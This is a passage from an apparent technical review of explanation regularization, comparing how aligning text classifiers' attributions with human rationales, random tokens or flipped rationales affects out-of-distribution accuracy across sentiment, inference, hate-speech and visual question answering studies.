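Rollout and input×gradient are harder to satisfy in this way because they cover all the layers. With ordinary training, the classifiers barely satisfied them at all. Rollout's AUC rose by 0.8 points and input×gradient's by 3.1. Yet the classifiers guided by rollout gained 1.71 points of F1 on Movies, most of what attention gained. If that gain is real, greater reliance on the marked words is unlikely to explain it, since no attribution method detected much of an increase. (Its one-sided *p* is about 0.1,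 so it could also be chance.)

However, a classifier's behavior can change without its attributions changing. When Herrewijnen and colleagues added misleading punctuation to film reviews, stronger penalties made classifiers rely less on it, but the attribution method SHAP didn't show the change. DecompX could have missed a similar change, although it follows the network's internal calculations more closely.

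### Forcing the classifier to match the rationales

To find out what happens when a classifier really does match the rationales, Ferreira and colleagues used their constrained form of training, which holds the alignment penalty to a bound *b* close to its lowest achievable value. It looks for the network weights that minimize, and the multiplier μ ≥ 0 that maximizes,

classification loss + μ × (alignment penalty − *b*).

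The multiplier μ takes the place of the fixed penalty weight λ.

With rollout, the penalty on held-out sentences ended at 0.032 after training on the penalty alone, 0.064 after ordinary guided training and 0.033 after constrained training. With attention, the figures were 0.030, 0.040 and 0.034. None of the ordinary guided runs came close enough to the bound to pass the test for constrained classifiers.

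| Constrained training | Attention | Rollout | Input×gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Guided by rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Guided by input×gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

Even with a strict bound on attention, the AUC for DecompX was slightly below its ordinary value of 57.5. A bound on rollout raised it to 81.3 and also raised the AUC for every other attribution method, so these classifiers almost certainly relied more on the rationale words. A bound on input×gradient had a similar but weaker effect.

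Classification suffered, however. The next table gives macro F1 and lists the test sets by average length.

| Test set | Average tokens | Ordinary training | Constrained attention | Constrained rollout | Constrained input×gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (ID) | 25 | 94.36 | 94.45 | 91.11 | 91.59 |
| Amazon | 107 | 83.89 | 83.38 | 81.44 | 79.95 |
| Yelp | 168 | 94.41 | 94.52 | 92.40 | 88.99 |
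| IMDb | 288 | 91.20 | 90.65 | 89.19 | 83.35 |
| Movies | 786 | 91.01 | 90.59 | 89.56 | 75.80 |

Rollout and input×gradient lowered F1 on every test set. Attention made little difference, and its earlier OOD gains disappeared. Ferreira and colleagues say in their summary that constrained attention improves OOD classification, but it scored below ordinary training on three of the four OOD datasets.

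They conclude that greater reliance on plausible words does not seem to cause the OOD gains. The versions with the best OOD scores hardly changed their reliance, and the versions that changed it most had lower scores.

### What the losses under constraint can show

With rollout, the constraint made the classifier worse on every dataset, but less so on unfamiliar data than on SST. F1 fell by 3.25 points on SST, 2.45 on Amazon, 2.01 on both Yelp and IMDb, and 1.45 on Movies. Yelp is the fairest comparison because ordinary classifiers score almost the same there as on SST. If reliance on the marked words made classifiers less robust, we would expect larger drops on the unfamiliar data.

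This pattern is compatible with the original hypothesis that relying on the rationale helps on OOD data, if a larger general drop in performance hides the benefit. But text length could also explain it. In a sentence of 25 tokens, a single unmarked word may be essential, while the opinion in a long review usually appears in several places. A classifier that ignores part of the evidence should then lose less performance on long reviews, even if relying on marked words has no special benefit on OOD data.

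With input×gradient, the losses instead grow steadily with text length, from 2.77 points on SST to 15.21 on Movies. On the 50 annotated Yelp reviews, which average only 84 tokens, the same classifiers scored slightly higher than the ordinary ones (94.51 against 93.71). Fifty reviews are too few to establish an improvement, but the contrast with the full Yelp set suggests that these classifiers, which were trained only on short sentences, have trouble with long texts.

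Training with this constraint was also unstable. Only about one run in three reduced both the classification loss and the penalty, and Ferreira and colleagues trained more models until they had 15 that did. Even among these, F1 on Movies had a standard deviation of 15.1 points, so the drop to 75.80 is poor evidence about the effect of relying on opinion words.

The constraint also requires more than greater reliance on the rationale words. With rollout, it pushes the classifier to give every marked word the same share of the score and every unmarked word none. But SST's rationales include words like "the" and can mark praise in a negative review, so a classifier could lose accuracy by following these targets too closely, even if giving somewhat more weight to words such as "greatest" would help.

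The change in reliance also did not carry over fully to unfamiliar text. Constrained rollout raised DecompX's AUC by 23.8 points on SST but by only 7.6 on the annotated Yelp reviews. The Movies reviews were too long for DecompX, but input×gradient could handle them and gave an AUC of 58.1 after ordinary training and 59.3 after constrained rollout training. It is therefore unclear how much more these classifiers relied on the marked words in Movies, where their F1 fell by 1.45 points.

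Ferreira and colleagues used one task and one base model. They think other tasks are unlikely to give different results, but they didn't test this. Sentiment analysis may offer little room for improvement, because ordinary classifiers already scored above 90 on three of the four unfamiliar datasets.

### Moderate reliance

OOD accuracy might be highest somewhere between ordinary guided training, which hardly changes reliance, and a constraint that pushes the match to its limit. Ferreira and colleagues could have tested this with the five classifiers they trained at each λ value up to 100, because the penalty fell gradually towards its minimum. But they report only the two losses on held-out SST sentences, so we can't tell from their results whether OOD accuracy rises and then falls.

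They take the rise in classification loss at higher values of λ as a sign that the two goals conflict. But a higher loss doesn't have to mean more errors. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.22, but the classifier still gives the right answer. Joshi and colleagues found no drop in OOD accuracy with a λ of 100 or 300 for input×gradient, but they used only three seeds and did not check reliance on the rationale words with another attribution method.

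Research on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture, comes closer to testing moderate reliance. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) used human annotations of the regions that matter for each question. One of their datasets, CLEVR-XAI, has computer-generated pictures in which the relevant objects are known exactly. They created OOD data by changing how often different types of question occurred.

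Their full method adds four terms to the usual loss. One pulls gradient attributions towards the marked regions, as in explanation regularization. Another penalizes attributions on unmarked regions. The other two use altered pictures and require the model to still answer correctly when given only the marked regions, and to be uncertain when given only the unmarked ones. The table shows results on CLEVR-XAI for the UpDn model. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human scores, multiplied by 100.

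| Training | Accuracy (ID) | Accuracy (OOD) | Accuracy with marked regions only | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.37 | 36.80 | 48.82 | 28.82 |
| Attributions pulled towards marked regions | 72.04 | 41.61 | 61.19 | 37.20 |
| Extra pictures with random regions hidden | 71.73 | 39.08 | 73.59 | 17.32 |
| Extra pictures with unmarked regions hidden | 71.87 | 40.91 | 76.94 | 16.27 |
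| All four additions | 72.82 | 43.78 | 76.65 | 22.67 |

Pulling the attributions towards the marked regions raised plausibility by 8.4 points and OOD accuracy by 4.8, with a small ID gain, as the hypothesis behind explanation regularization predicts. The model's accuracy on questions when it saw only the marked regions also rose by 12 points, although no part of the input was hidden during training. This is evidence that the model's behavior changed as well as its attributions.

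However, when the same model was given *only* the unmarked regions, the average probability of its chosen answer rose from 55% to 64%. It should have fallen if the model depended on the marked regions. The full method had the best OOD accuracy but lower plausibility than ordinary training, so accuracy can rise without attributions matching human judgment more closely.

Ying and colleagues grouped four million individual predictions by the faithfulness of their attributions to see when plausibility, or how well an attribution matches the human annotation, matters. When attributions were most faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time for the most plausible ones and about 12.5% of the time for the least plausible. When attributions were least faithful, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. Ying and colleagues suggest that supervision helps by making faithful explanations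 more plausible.

As they acknowledge, this relationship need not be causal. A question about one obvious object could lead to both a correct answer and a clear attribution, while a confusing question could lead to a wrong answer and an unclear attribution. Their suggestion could explain the full method's gain only if plausibility also rose among faithfully explained answers while falling on average.

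Constrained rollout seems to contradict the suggestion, because it made a faithful attribution much more plausible but lowered accuracy. However, the marked objects in CLEVR-XAI hold nearly all the visual evidence for an answer, while the unmarked words in a review often help to decide the label. Greater reliance on marked evidence could therefore help in CLEVR-XAI but lower accuracy in sentiment analysis.

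Attribution penalties worked less well on pictures with planted cues. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers to recognize clothing in pictures where a colored square, the background or the color of the whole picture was also a cue to the answer. They tested the classifiers on pictures in which these cues were random. On average, the penalties increased the clothing's share of the attribution by up to 14 percentage points but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra pictures that showed only the clothing raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

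These accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the penalty weight based on the score on the test pictures with random hints. They also measured reliance directly, as accuracy on pictures with only the clothing minus accuracy on pictures with only the misleading cue. A classifier that got 70% of the first kind right and 40% of the second would score 30 points. The test needs no attribution method, and researchers could apply it to text by planting a misleading cue.

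### Checking faithfulness on unfamiliar text

The evidence about reliance is weakest on OOD text, where it matters most. Standard tests of faithfulness remove words and observe the prediction. One is sufficiency, applied here to the words with the highest attributions instead of a human rationale. Another is comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction falls without them:

comprehensiveness = *p*(label | whole text) − *p*(label | text without the highest-scoring words)

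Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, fine-tuned BERT on one set of reviews and tested five attribution methods on others. Contrary to their expectation, faithfulness scores were often higher on the out-of-distribution data. Randomly assigned attributions also scored higher in many cases, so the increase is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

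The table shows sufficiency, which they rescaled so that higher is better. The last column multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Training and test data | Random scores | Input×gradient | Attention | Attention × its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, tested on SST | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| SST, tested on IMDb | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| SST, tested on Yelp | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
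| Yelp, tested on Yelp | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Yelp, tested on SST | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

For the classifier trained on Yelp, the measured faithfulness of input×gradient rises from 0.24 on Yelp to 0.41 on SST, but that of random scores rises by just as much, so the increase alone doesn't show that the method is more faithful on SST. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting an attribution method on OOD data only if it beats random scores, and trusting it more the further it is ahead. Removing words is also a problem because, as Kamp and colleagues point out, it often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical text to which classifiers react unpredictably.

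This weakens the OOD checks on Movies, where Ferreira and colleagues could not use ALTI or DecompX. For classifiers trained on SST, input×gradient was no better than random scores on sufficiency on IMDb, and barely better on Yelp. It beat random scores slightly on comprehensiveness, with 0.27 against 0.23 on IMDb. The classifiers in the two studies differ, but input×gradient scores on long, unfamiliar reviews are weak evidence of what a classifier relies on.

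Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained classifiers on only the words selected by an attribution method. A classifier trained on SST reached an F1 of 88.1 on Yelp using the tenth of each review selected by attention multiplied by its gradient, compared with 87.9 for one that read the full text. With words selected by input×gradient, it reached only 59.6. A classifier can therefore rely entirely on a few words without losing OOD performance, but this depends on which words are selected. The selected words were those useful to the model, which may differ from the words people would mark.

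### Choosing a classifier without OOD data

Because OOD scores vary so much between seeds, a developer would like to identify the good runs before using them on unfamiliar text. Ferreira and colleagues looked for a measure that could do this. Neither F1 on held-out SST sentences nor the plausibility of DecompX attributions on those sentences was clearly related to OOD F1. Plausibility on the OOD reviews, measured with input×gradient, didn't predict OOD F1 either.

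The ID scores may have been too similar to reveal a relationship with OOD performance. Among the ordinary classifiers, F1 on the held-out sentences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, or about five of the 872 sentences. Differences that small could be mostly luck. A developer therefore can't rank these runs by ID score, but ID and OOD performance may still be related in general.

Ying and colleagues did find a strong correlation (0.86) between ID and OOD accuracy across about 100 versions of UpDn. Their versions had different training objectives, so they differed in more than the seed, and the ID test set had about 21,000 questions. Adding measures of plausibility and faithfulness, or tests of how the model behaves when some regions are hidden, did not improve the prediction of OOD accuracy. So even where ID accuracy is a useful guide, a developer gains nothing from also preferring the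 model with the most plausible explanations.

Labeling a small sample from the intended source is safer. With 200 reviews and an accuracy of around 92%, the standard error is about 2 points, which is too large to separate two good classifiers but small enough to detect a run whose accuracy has fallen to 80%. Since explanation regularization may help mainly by preventing bad runs, a developer who can screen them out this way might need it less.

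A sample from another unfamiliar source would not be a reliable substitute. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters on natural language inference and tested them on seven OOD datasets. They tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and used its ID accuracy at each point to predict its OOD scores. Depending on the model, scoring above the prediction on one dataset sometimes went with scoring above it on another, and sometimes with scoring below it. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

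A developer who has unlabeled texts from the intended source may be able to estimate OOD accuracy from how often pairs of classifiers give the same answer. For some groups of classifiers, this agreement rate changes from ID to OOD data in the same way as accuracy does. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that, when the classifiers come from a single pre-trained model, the method works reliably only if their final layers start from different random weights. It also requires ID accuracy to track OOD accuracy, which it did not do across Ferreira and colleagues' runs. The method may therefore be more useful for comparing different base models than for picking the best seed.

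## Whether random words work as well as human rationales

An alignment penalty gives the classifier information about which words people consider important, but it also restricts how the classifier can spread its attention, whichever words are marked. This restriction alone can improve generalization, because a less flexible model memorizes fewer chance patterns in its training data. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that human knowledge caused it.

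A random-token control separates the two effects. For the review "I hate this movie", the human marks are (0, 1, 0, 0). The control moves the mark to a random word, which might give (0, 0, 0, 1), and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. The restriction explains the gain if random marks help as much as human ones, while the knowledge in the human marks explains it if only they help. Since both may contribute, a study has to compare human marks, random marks and ordinary training.

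### Shuffled explanations in natural language inference

To check that their gains did not come from the restriction alone, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target attention values among the words within each sentence of a pair. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, with the two parts of MNLI averaged.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Human explanations | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
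| SNLI (ID) | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MNLI | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |

Shuffled targets did worse than no penalty on all of these tests, so the restriction alone was harmful. Comparing human explanations with ordinary training therefore understates how much their content helps. If the two effects add up, the 0.40-point gain on SNLI combines a 0.67-point gain from the content with a 0.27-point loss from the restriction.

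The control also tests whether the gain on SNLI-hard comes from the penalty making BERT attend more to the first sentence. Shuffling within each sentence doesn't change that sentence's share of the target, so shuffled targets should shift BERT's attention between the sentences in much the same way. But accuracy on SNLI-hard fell, which suggests that attending to the right words matters too. This remains an inference, because Stacey and colleagues don't report where the attention went after training with shuffled targets.

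### Random tokens in sentiment, hate speech and stance

Herrewijnen and colleagues found that random tokens often worked as well as human rationales. They trained BERT and DeBERTa on full-length film reviews, SST, HateXplain and VAST (reader comments labeled for their stance on a topic). For each dataset, they used 100, 200 and 500 texts and the full training set, and compared five penalties with three seeds each.

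The random control replaces each text's rationale with the same number of randomly chosen unmarked tokens, or with all the unmarked tokens if there are too few. This control is harsher than shuffling because it directs attention to words that nobody marked. On SST, where people marked 10 of 22 tokens on average, the random target covers most of the remaining 12.

The sentiment classifiers were tested on Yelp, product reviews and two sets of difficult sentences. The hate-speech and stance classifiers were also tested on data from other sources. The table shows BERT's F1, averaged over the OOD datasets and, for the two regularized versions, over all five penalties.

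| Training data | Texts | Ordinary | Human rationales | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| | 200 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| | 500 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| | 1,472 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| SST | 100 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| | 200 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| | 500 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | 6,541 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| HateXplain | 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
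| | 200 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| | 500 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | 14,102 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| VAST | 100 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| | 200 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| | 519 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Human rationales and random tokens never differ by more than about 3 points in these averages. The differences are larger for individual penalties, but not always in the same direction. With 100 film reviews, squared error scored 0.66 with human rationales and 0.43 with random tokens, while order loss scored 0.41 with human rationales and 0.53 with random tokens.

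Human rationales did somewhat better on ID data. On the film reviews, their average F1 was 2 to 8 points higher than that of random tokens at all four training-set sizes. The test set has only 189 reviews, so the smaller differences amount to three or four reviews.

### Ordinary classifiers that barely learned

The large gains in the table are weak evidence about either kind of target, because the baselines failed. On SST with 200 sentences, ordinary BERT had an F1 of 0.37 even on ID data, while a classifier that gives every sentence the same label would score about 0.33.

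When trained on 500 film reviews, ordinary BERT scored 0.74 on in-distribution data, with a standard deviation of 0.16. It scored 0.83 on unaltered reviews when half of its 500 training reviews contained punctuation planted as a misleading cue. Training on clean data should not give worse results than training on altered data, so at least one of the three clean runs probably failed. If so, the 20-point gain in the table is mostly a recovery from bad runs, which human and random targets achieved equally well.

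Herrewijnen and colleagues' search for training settings probably caused some of the failures, because it allowed learning rates as low as 0.00000001. For ordinary BERT trained on 100 hate-speech posts, the search selected 0.00000002, about a thousandth of a typical rate. At that rate, the weights hardly change during training.

The full training sets are more informative, except for VAST, where every average is below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing between two labels. On film reviews, human rationales and random tokens each changed the OOD average by less than half a point. Human rationales gained 1.8 points on SST and 1.9 on HateXplain, while random tokens gained 0.5 on each. So where the ordinary classifier trained properly, random tokens were similar to human rationales mainly because neither made much difference.

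On HateXplain, the penalties lowered BERT's average OOD performance with 100 to 500 training posts but raised it with the full training set. Herrewijnen and colleagues' statement that regularization improved OOD performance on every dataset except HateXplain is therefore not true of the full set. DeBERTa's average with the full set also rose, from 0.37 to 0.44 with human rationales and 0.40 with random tokens, although individual results varied by up to 0.30 between seeds. BERT's ID results on HateXplain are unavailable because the published table repeats the SST results in their place.

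DeBERTa's other OOD results are mostly unusable. On SST, 19 of the 20 comparisons between human and random targets show identical scores and standard deviations on all four test sets, as do 14 of the 15 comparisons for stance. The same classifiers have different ID scores, so the identical OOD figures are probably copying errors. The results do differ for the full set of film reviews, where the penalties lowered the average score from 0.78 for ordinary DeBERTa to 0.65 with human rationales and 0.64 with random tokens.

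Another baseline was meant to test the effect of a restriction without any marked words, by pushing BERT to spread its attention evenly. It performed about as well as ordinary training. But the published procedure seems to concentrate attention on a few words instead. The penalty is based on entropy, which is highest when attention is even. It is multiplied by a balance modifier (initial classification loss divided by initial penalty), which makes the product positive whatever sign the penalty has. Training therefore minimizes a positive multiple of entropy, which makes attention less even. Unless the code differs from the description, the experiment doesn't show what evenly spread attention would do.

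### Explanations that stay the same

If human rationales changed which words BERT relied on, an attribution method not used in the training loss should show the change. Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates a token's contribution by comparing predictions for many versions of the text with and without that token. They measured how well the SHAP scores matched human rationales using AUC, where 50% is chance.

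On the full SST training set, the squared-error penalty with human rationales raised the AUC of attention from 49% to 77%. The AUC of SHAP was 64% with ordinary training, 60% with human rationales and 61% with random tokens. By this measure, BERT used much the same words whether it was trained with human rationales or random tokens, which would explain why accuracy was similar. Ferreira and colleagues had also found that attributions not included in the loss barely changed when attention guided the training.

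### Marking every word except the rationale

In *BERT, but Better*, a master's thesis that Herrewijnen and Nguyen helped supervise, Pieke (2023) used the opposite of the human rationale as a control. This control swaps every 0 and 1 in the rationale, so the classifier has to attend to the words people did *not* highlight. Pieke trained BERT on up to 1,200 film reviews with six seeds and tested it on Yelp reviews and BeerAdvocate beer reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent with the full training set.

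| Training | Film reviews (ID) | Yelp | BeerAdvocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 95.0 | 65.0 |
| Human rationales | 84.6 | 96.0 | 65.6 |
| Flipped rationales | 86.0 | 95.1 | 63.8 |

The flipped rationales did best on ID data, but human rationales did better on both OOD datasets. On Yelp, Welch's t-test gives a one-sided *p* of about 0.02 for the difference. The result on beer reviews is less clear, because human rationales had higher accuracy but flipped ones had a slightly higher F1 (0.696 against 0.689).

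With 200 or fewer training reviews, both targets clearly beat ordinary training, but the advantage mostly disappeared from about 400 reviews. The pattern did not hold on a second task, detecting emotions in short texts. With 100 training texts, ordinary BERT clearly did better than BERT trained with either target.

As Pieke points out, flipping also changes the number of marked words. People highlighted about 10% of the words in the film reviews, so the flipped target marks about nine times as many, which is close to spreading attention evenly. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether human rationales did better on Yelp because they mark the right words or because they mark fewer.

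### The overfitting explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the penalty acts as noise that makes it harder for a classifier to overfit (memorize its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones). To test this, they shuffled the training labels. The texts then contain no information about the labels, so a classifier can lower its training loss only by memorizing.

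Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and ordinary DeBERTa after about 70. With a penalty, neither model converged during the run, and the loss curves for human and random targets were similar.

The experiment supports the claim that the penalty slows memorization, but it can't show that human and random targets are equivalent. Human rationales justify the original labels. Once the labels are shuffled, "hate" no longer explains the label of "I hate this movie", so the human rationale is as useless as a random one. The two curves should look alike even if human rationales help when the labels are correct.

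Differences in learning rate may also have contributed. The runs lasted about 150 steps, roughly five passes through 500 texts, so they may have used the settings listed for 500 film reviews. Those settings give ordinary BERT a slightly higher learning rate than the squared-error version, and ordinary DeBERTa twice the rate of the absolute-error version. At those rates, the ordinary models would have memorized faster anyway.

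Overfitting is consistent with the effect of training-set size, since large models memorize small training sets most easily. But if it is the whole explanation, a standard remedy such as stopping training earlier should bring the same benefit without any marked words. None of these text experiments includes that comparison.

### The same dispute in visual question answering

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) makes a similar comparison for models that answer questions about pictures. It studies two methods that train a model to be more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. In the dataset it uses, VQA-CPv2, the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, so a model that learns to guess the most common answer fails on the test data.

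The ordinary model had a test accuracy of 40.1%. One method raised this to 48.2% with human cues, 48.0% with deliberately irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random ones. The other reached 49.1% with human cues and 49.1% to 49.2% with the alternatives. None of the differences between cues was statistically significant.

Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by reducing the model's reliance on the common training answers. They then built a penalty that uses no cues and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it reached 48.9% accuracy. On a dataset where the common answers stay the same between training and test, all these methods lowered accuracy.

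Later work limits this conclusion. Ying and colleagues repeated the check for VisFIS, their combination of four training objectives, and found that random supervision did not produce its gains. They concluded that VisFIS learns from the content of the supervision and does not benefit only from the restriction it imposes.

The human cues may also have been poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many training and test questions lack the visual information needed to answer them. In one dataset, an average of 5.4 objects per question counted as relevant when chosen by position alone, but only 2.6 when their meaning also had to match. If more than half of the "relevant" objects are irrelevant, it is less surprising that random ones do equally well.

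### A strong spurious cue

Human rationales had a clear advantage when Herrewijnen and colleagues added their punctuation cue to 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews, using exclamation marks for positive reviews and question marks for negative ones. The table gives BERT's F1 on unaltered reviews after training with the cue in 75% of reviews, and on reviews with the punctuation reversed after training with the cue in 25%.

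| Penalty | Unaltered reviews (75% altered in training): human | Random | Reversed cue (25% altered in training): human | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Absolute error | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Squared error | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Order loss | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Without a penalty, the scores were 0.55 on unaltered reviews and 0.07 on reversed ones. A squared-error penalty with human rationales raised the score on unaltered reviews by 28 points, while the same penalty with random tokens raised it by 2. Random tokens did as well as human rationales only with order loss.

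The advantage on unaltered reviews appeared only when the cue dominated the training data. With half the reviews altered, the five human versions averaged 0.83, the same as ordinary BERT, and the random versions averaged 0.79. With 75% altered, BERT had only 125 reviews without the cue to learn from, and guidance about the other words helped.

Human rationales reduced BERT's reliance on the punctuation but did not remove it. Most sentences in an unaltered review end in periods, so the planted cue gives little help and BERT must use the words. In a reversed review, the punctuation points to the wrong label, and BERT usually still followed it. After training with 75% altered reviews, no version of BERT scored above 0.01 on reversed reviews. With 25%, the best score was 0.27, which is still worse than guessing. Higher values of λ reduced the reliance further, but only with human rationales.

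The researchers never chose exclamation or question marks, which were the cue, as random tokens. A truly random selection would sometimes have included the cue and trained BERT to attend to it. Excluding it makes the comparison fairer, because both the human rationales and the random tokens direct attention away from the cue, and the difference must come from where they direct attention instead. The exclusion also required knowing the cue, so a developer who didn't know it couldn't build the same control.

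Without a penalty, DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation, scoring 0.88 on unaltered reviews when 75% of the training reviews were altered. An absolute-error penalty raised this to 0.94 with human rationales and 0.93 with random tokens. On reversed reviews, the model scored 0.37 with human rationales, 0.20 with random tokens and 0.05 without a penalty. With squared error, human rationales and random tokens again gave identical scores.

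The published standard deviations do not help in judging these differences. For BERT with human rationales, each penalty's standard deviations are the same at all three shares of altered reviews, which is implausible for separate experiments. Even so, the largest gaps on unaltered reviews, between 20 and 35 points with three of the penalties, are hard to attribute to chance.

For BERT with squared error and 75% altered reviews, SHAP's AUC was nearly the same with human rationales (55%), random tokens (52%) and neither (54%), although F1 on unaltered reviews differed by up to 28 points. SHAP did not detect this change, so unchanged SHAP scores in the other experiments are weak evidence that BERT was using the same words as before.

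### What could reconcile the two text studies

Shuffled targets lowered accuracy in natural language inference, while random tokens often did as well as human rationales in the other tasks. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrasting results.

| | Stacey and colleagues | Herrewijnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 550,152 | 100 to 14,102 |
| Seeds | 25 in the main comparison | 3 |
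| Guided attention | three selected heads, each compared with the target | average of all heads |
| Control | target values shuffled within each sentence | random unmarked tokens |
| Conversion of marks | division by the number of marks | softmax |

The small number of seeds explains much of the apparent conflict. On Yelp, with the full set of film reviews, F1 often varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.04 (4 points), so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 3 points. In Stacey and colleagues' results, human explanations beat shuffled ones by 0.7 points on SNLI and 1.9 on MNLI. A comparison with three seeds would usually not detect differences that small. The finding that random tokens did as well therefore shows only that any difference was within several points.

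Training-set size has the most direct support. Herrewijnen and colleagues and Pieke both varied it and found that a penalty helped most when there were few training texts, whatever its target, at least in sentiment analysis. With more than half a million sentence pairs, there is less danger of overfitting, so a random target could do harm without bringing any benefit. The results on the two largest datasets used by Herrewijnen and colleagues fit this explanation. With the full SST and HateXplain training sets, human rationales beat random tokens by just over 1 point on OOD data. The most direct check would be to test whether shuffled explanations help with only a few hundred sentence pairs, which nobody has done.

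Researchers have only partly tested how the choice of attention heads affects the results. Stacey and colleagues selected the three heads that gained most from human explanations. If they kept those heads for the shuffled targets, the comparison favored the human explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tried averaging BERT's top three heads and using attention rollout, and report that neither significantly changed their results. But they did not try comparing each head with the target separately, which is a stricter constraint than averaging the three.

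The way the researchers drew the random words can't alone explain the conflict. Herrewijnen and colleagues drew only words that people hadn't marked, while shuffling can select some of the marked words again. Their control should have done more harm than shuffling, not less.

The conversion of marks into targets is a better explanation, though still a conjecture. In a film review of average length, with 489 tokens and 33 marks, softmax gives each marked token a target of 0.0050 and every other token 0.0018. The random target has the same values, but the higher ones fall on 33 different tokens. The human and random targets therefore overlap by about 90%. With division, they would not overlap at all. Similar targets should produce similar classifiers, at least with KL divergence, absolute error and squared error, which use the converted values. Yet these three penalties also showed the largest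 gaps between human and random targets on unaltered reviews in the punctuation experiment, so the overlap doesn't always prevent a difference in results.

The penalty weight, λ, may also affect the comparison. Stacey and colleagues chose a λ of 1.0 for BERT using human explanations and mention no separate search for the shuffled ones, which might have done less harm with a smaller λ. Herrewijnen and colleagues list one λ and learning rate for each combination of penalty and training-set size, so the human and random versions apparently shared them. They compared human and random rationales at different values of λ only with the planted punctuation, where a higher λ improved results with human rationales on reversed reviews. It is unknown whether a higher λ would also lead to different results for human and random rationales on ordinary OOD data.
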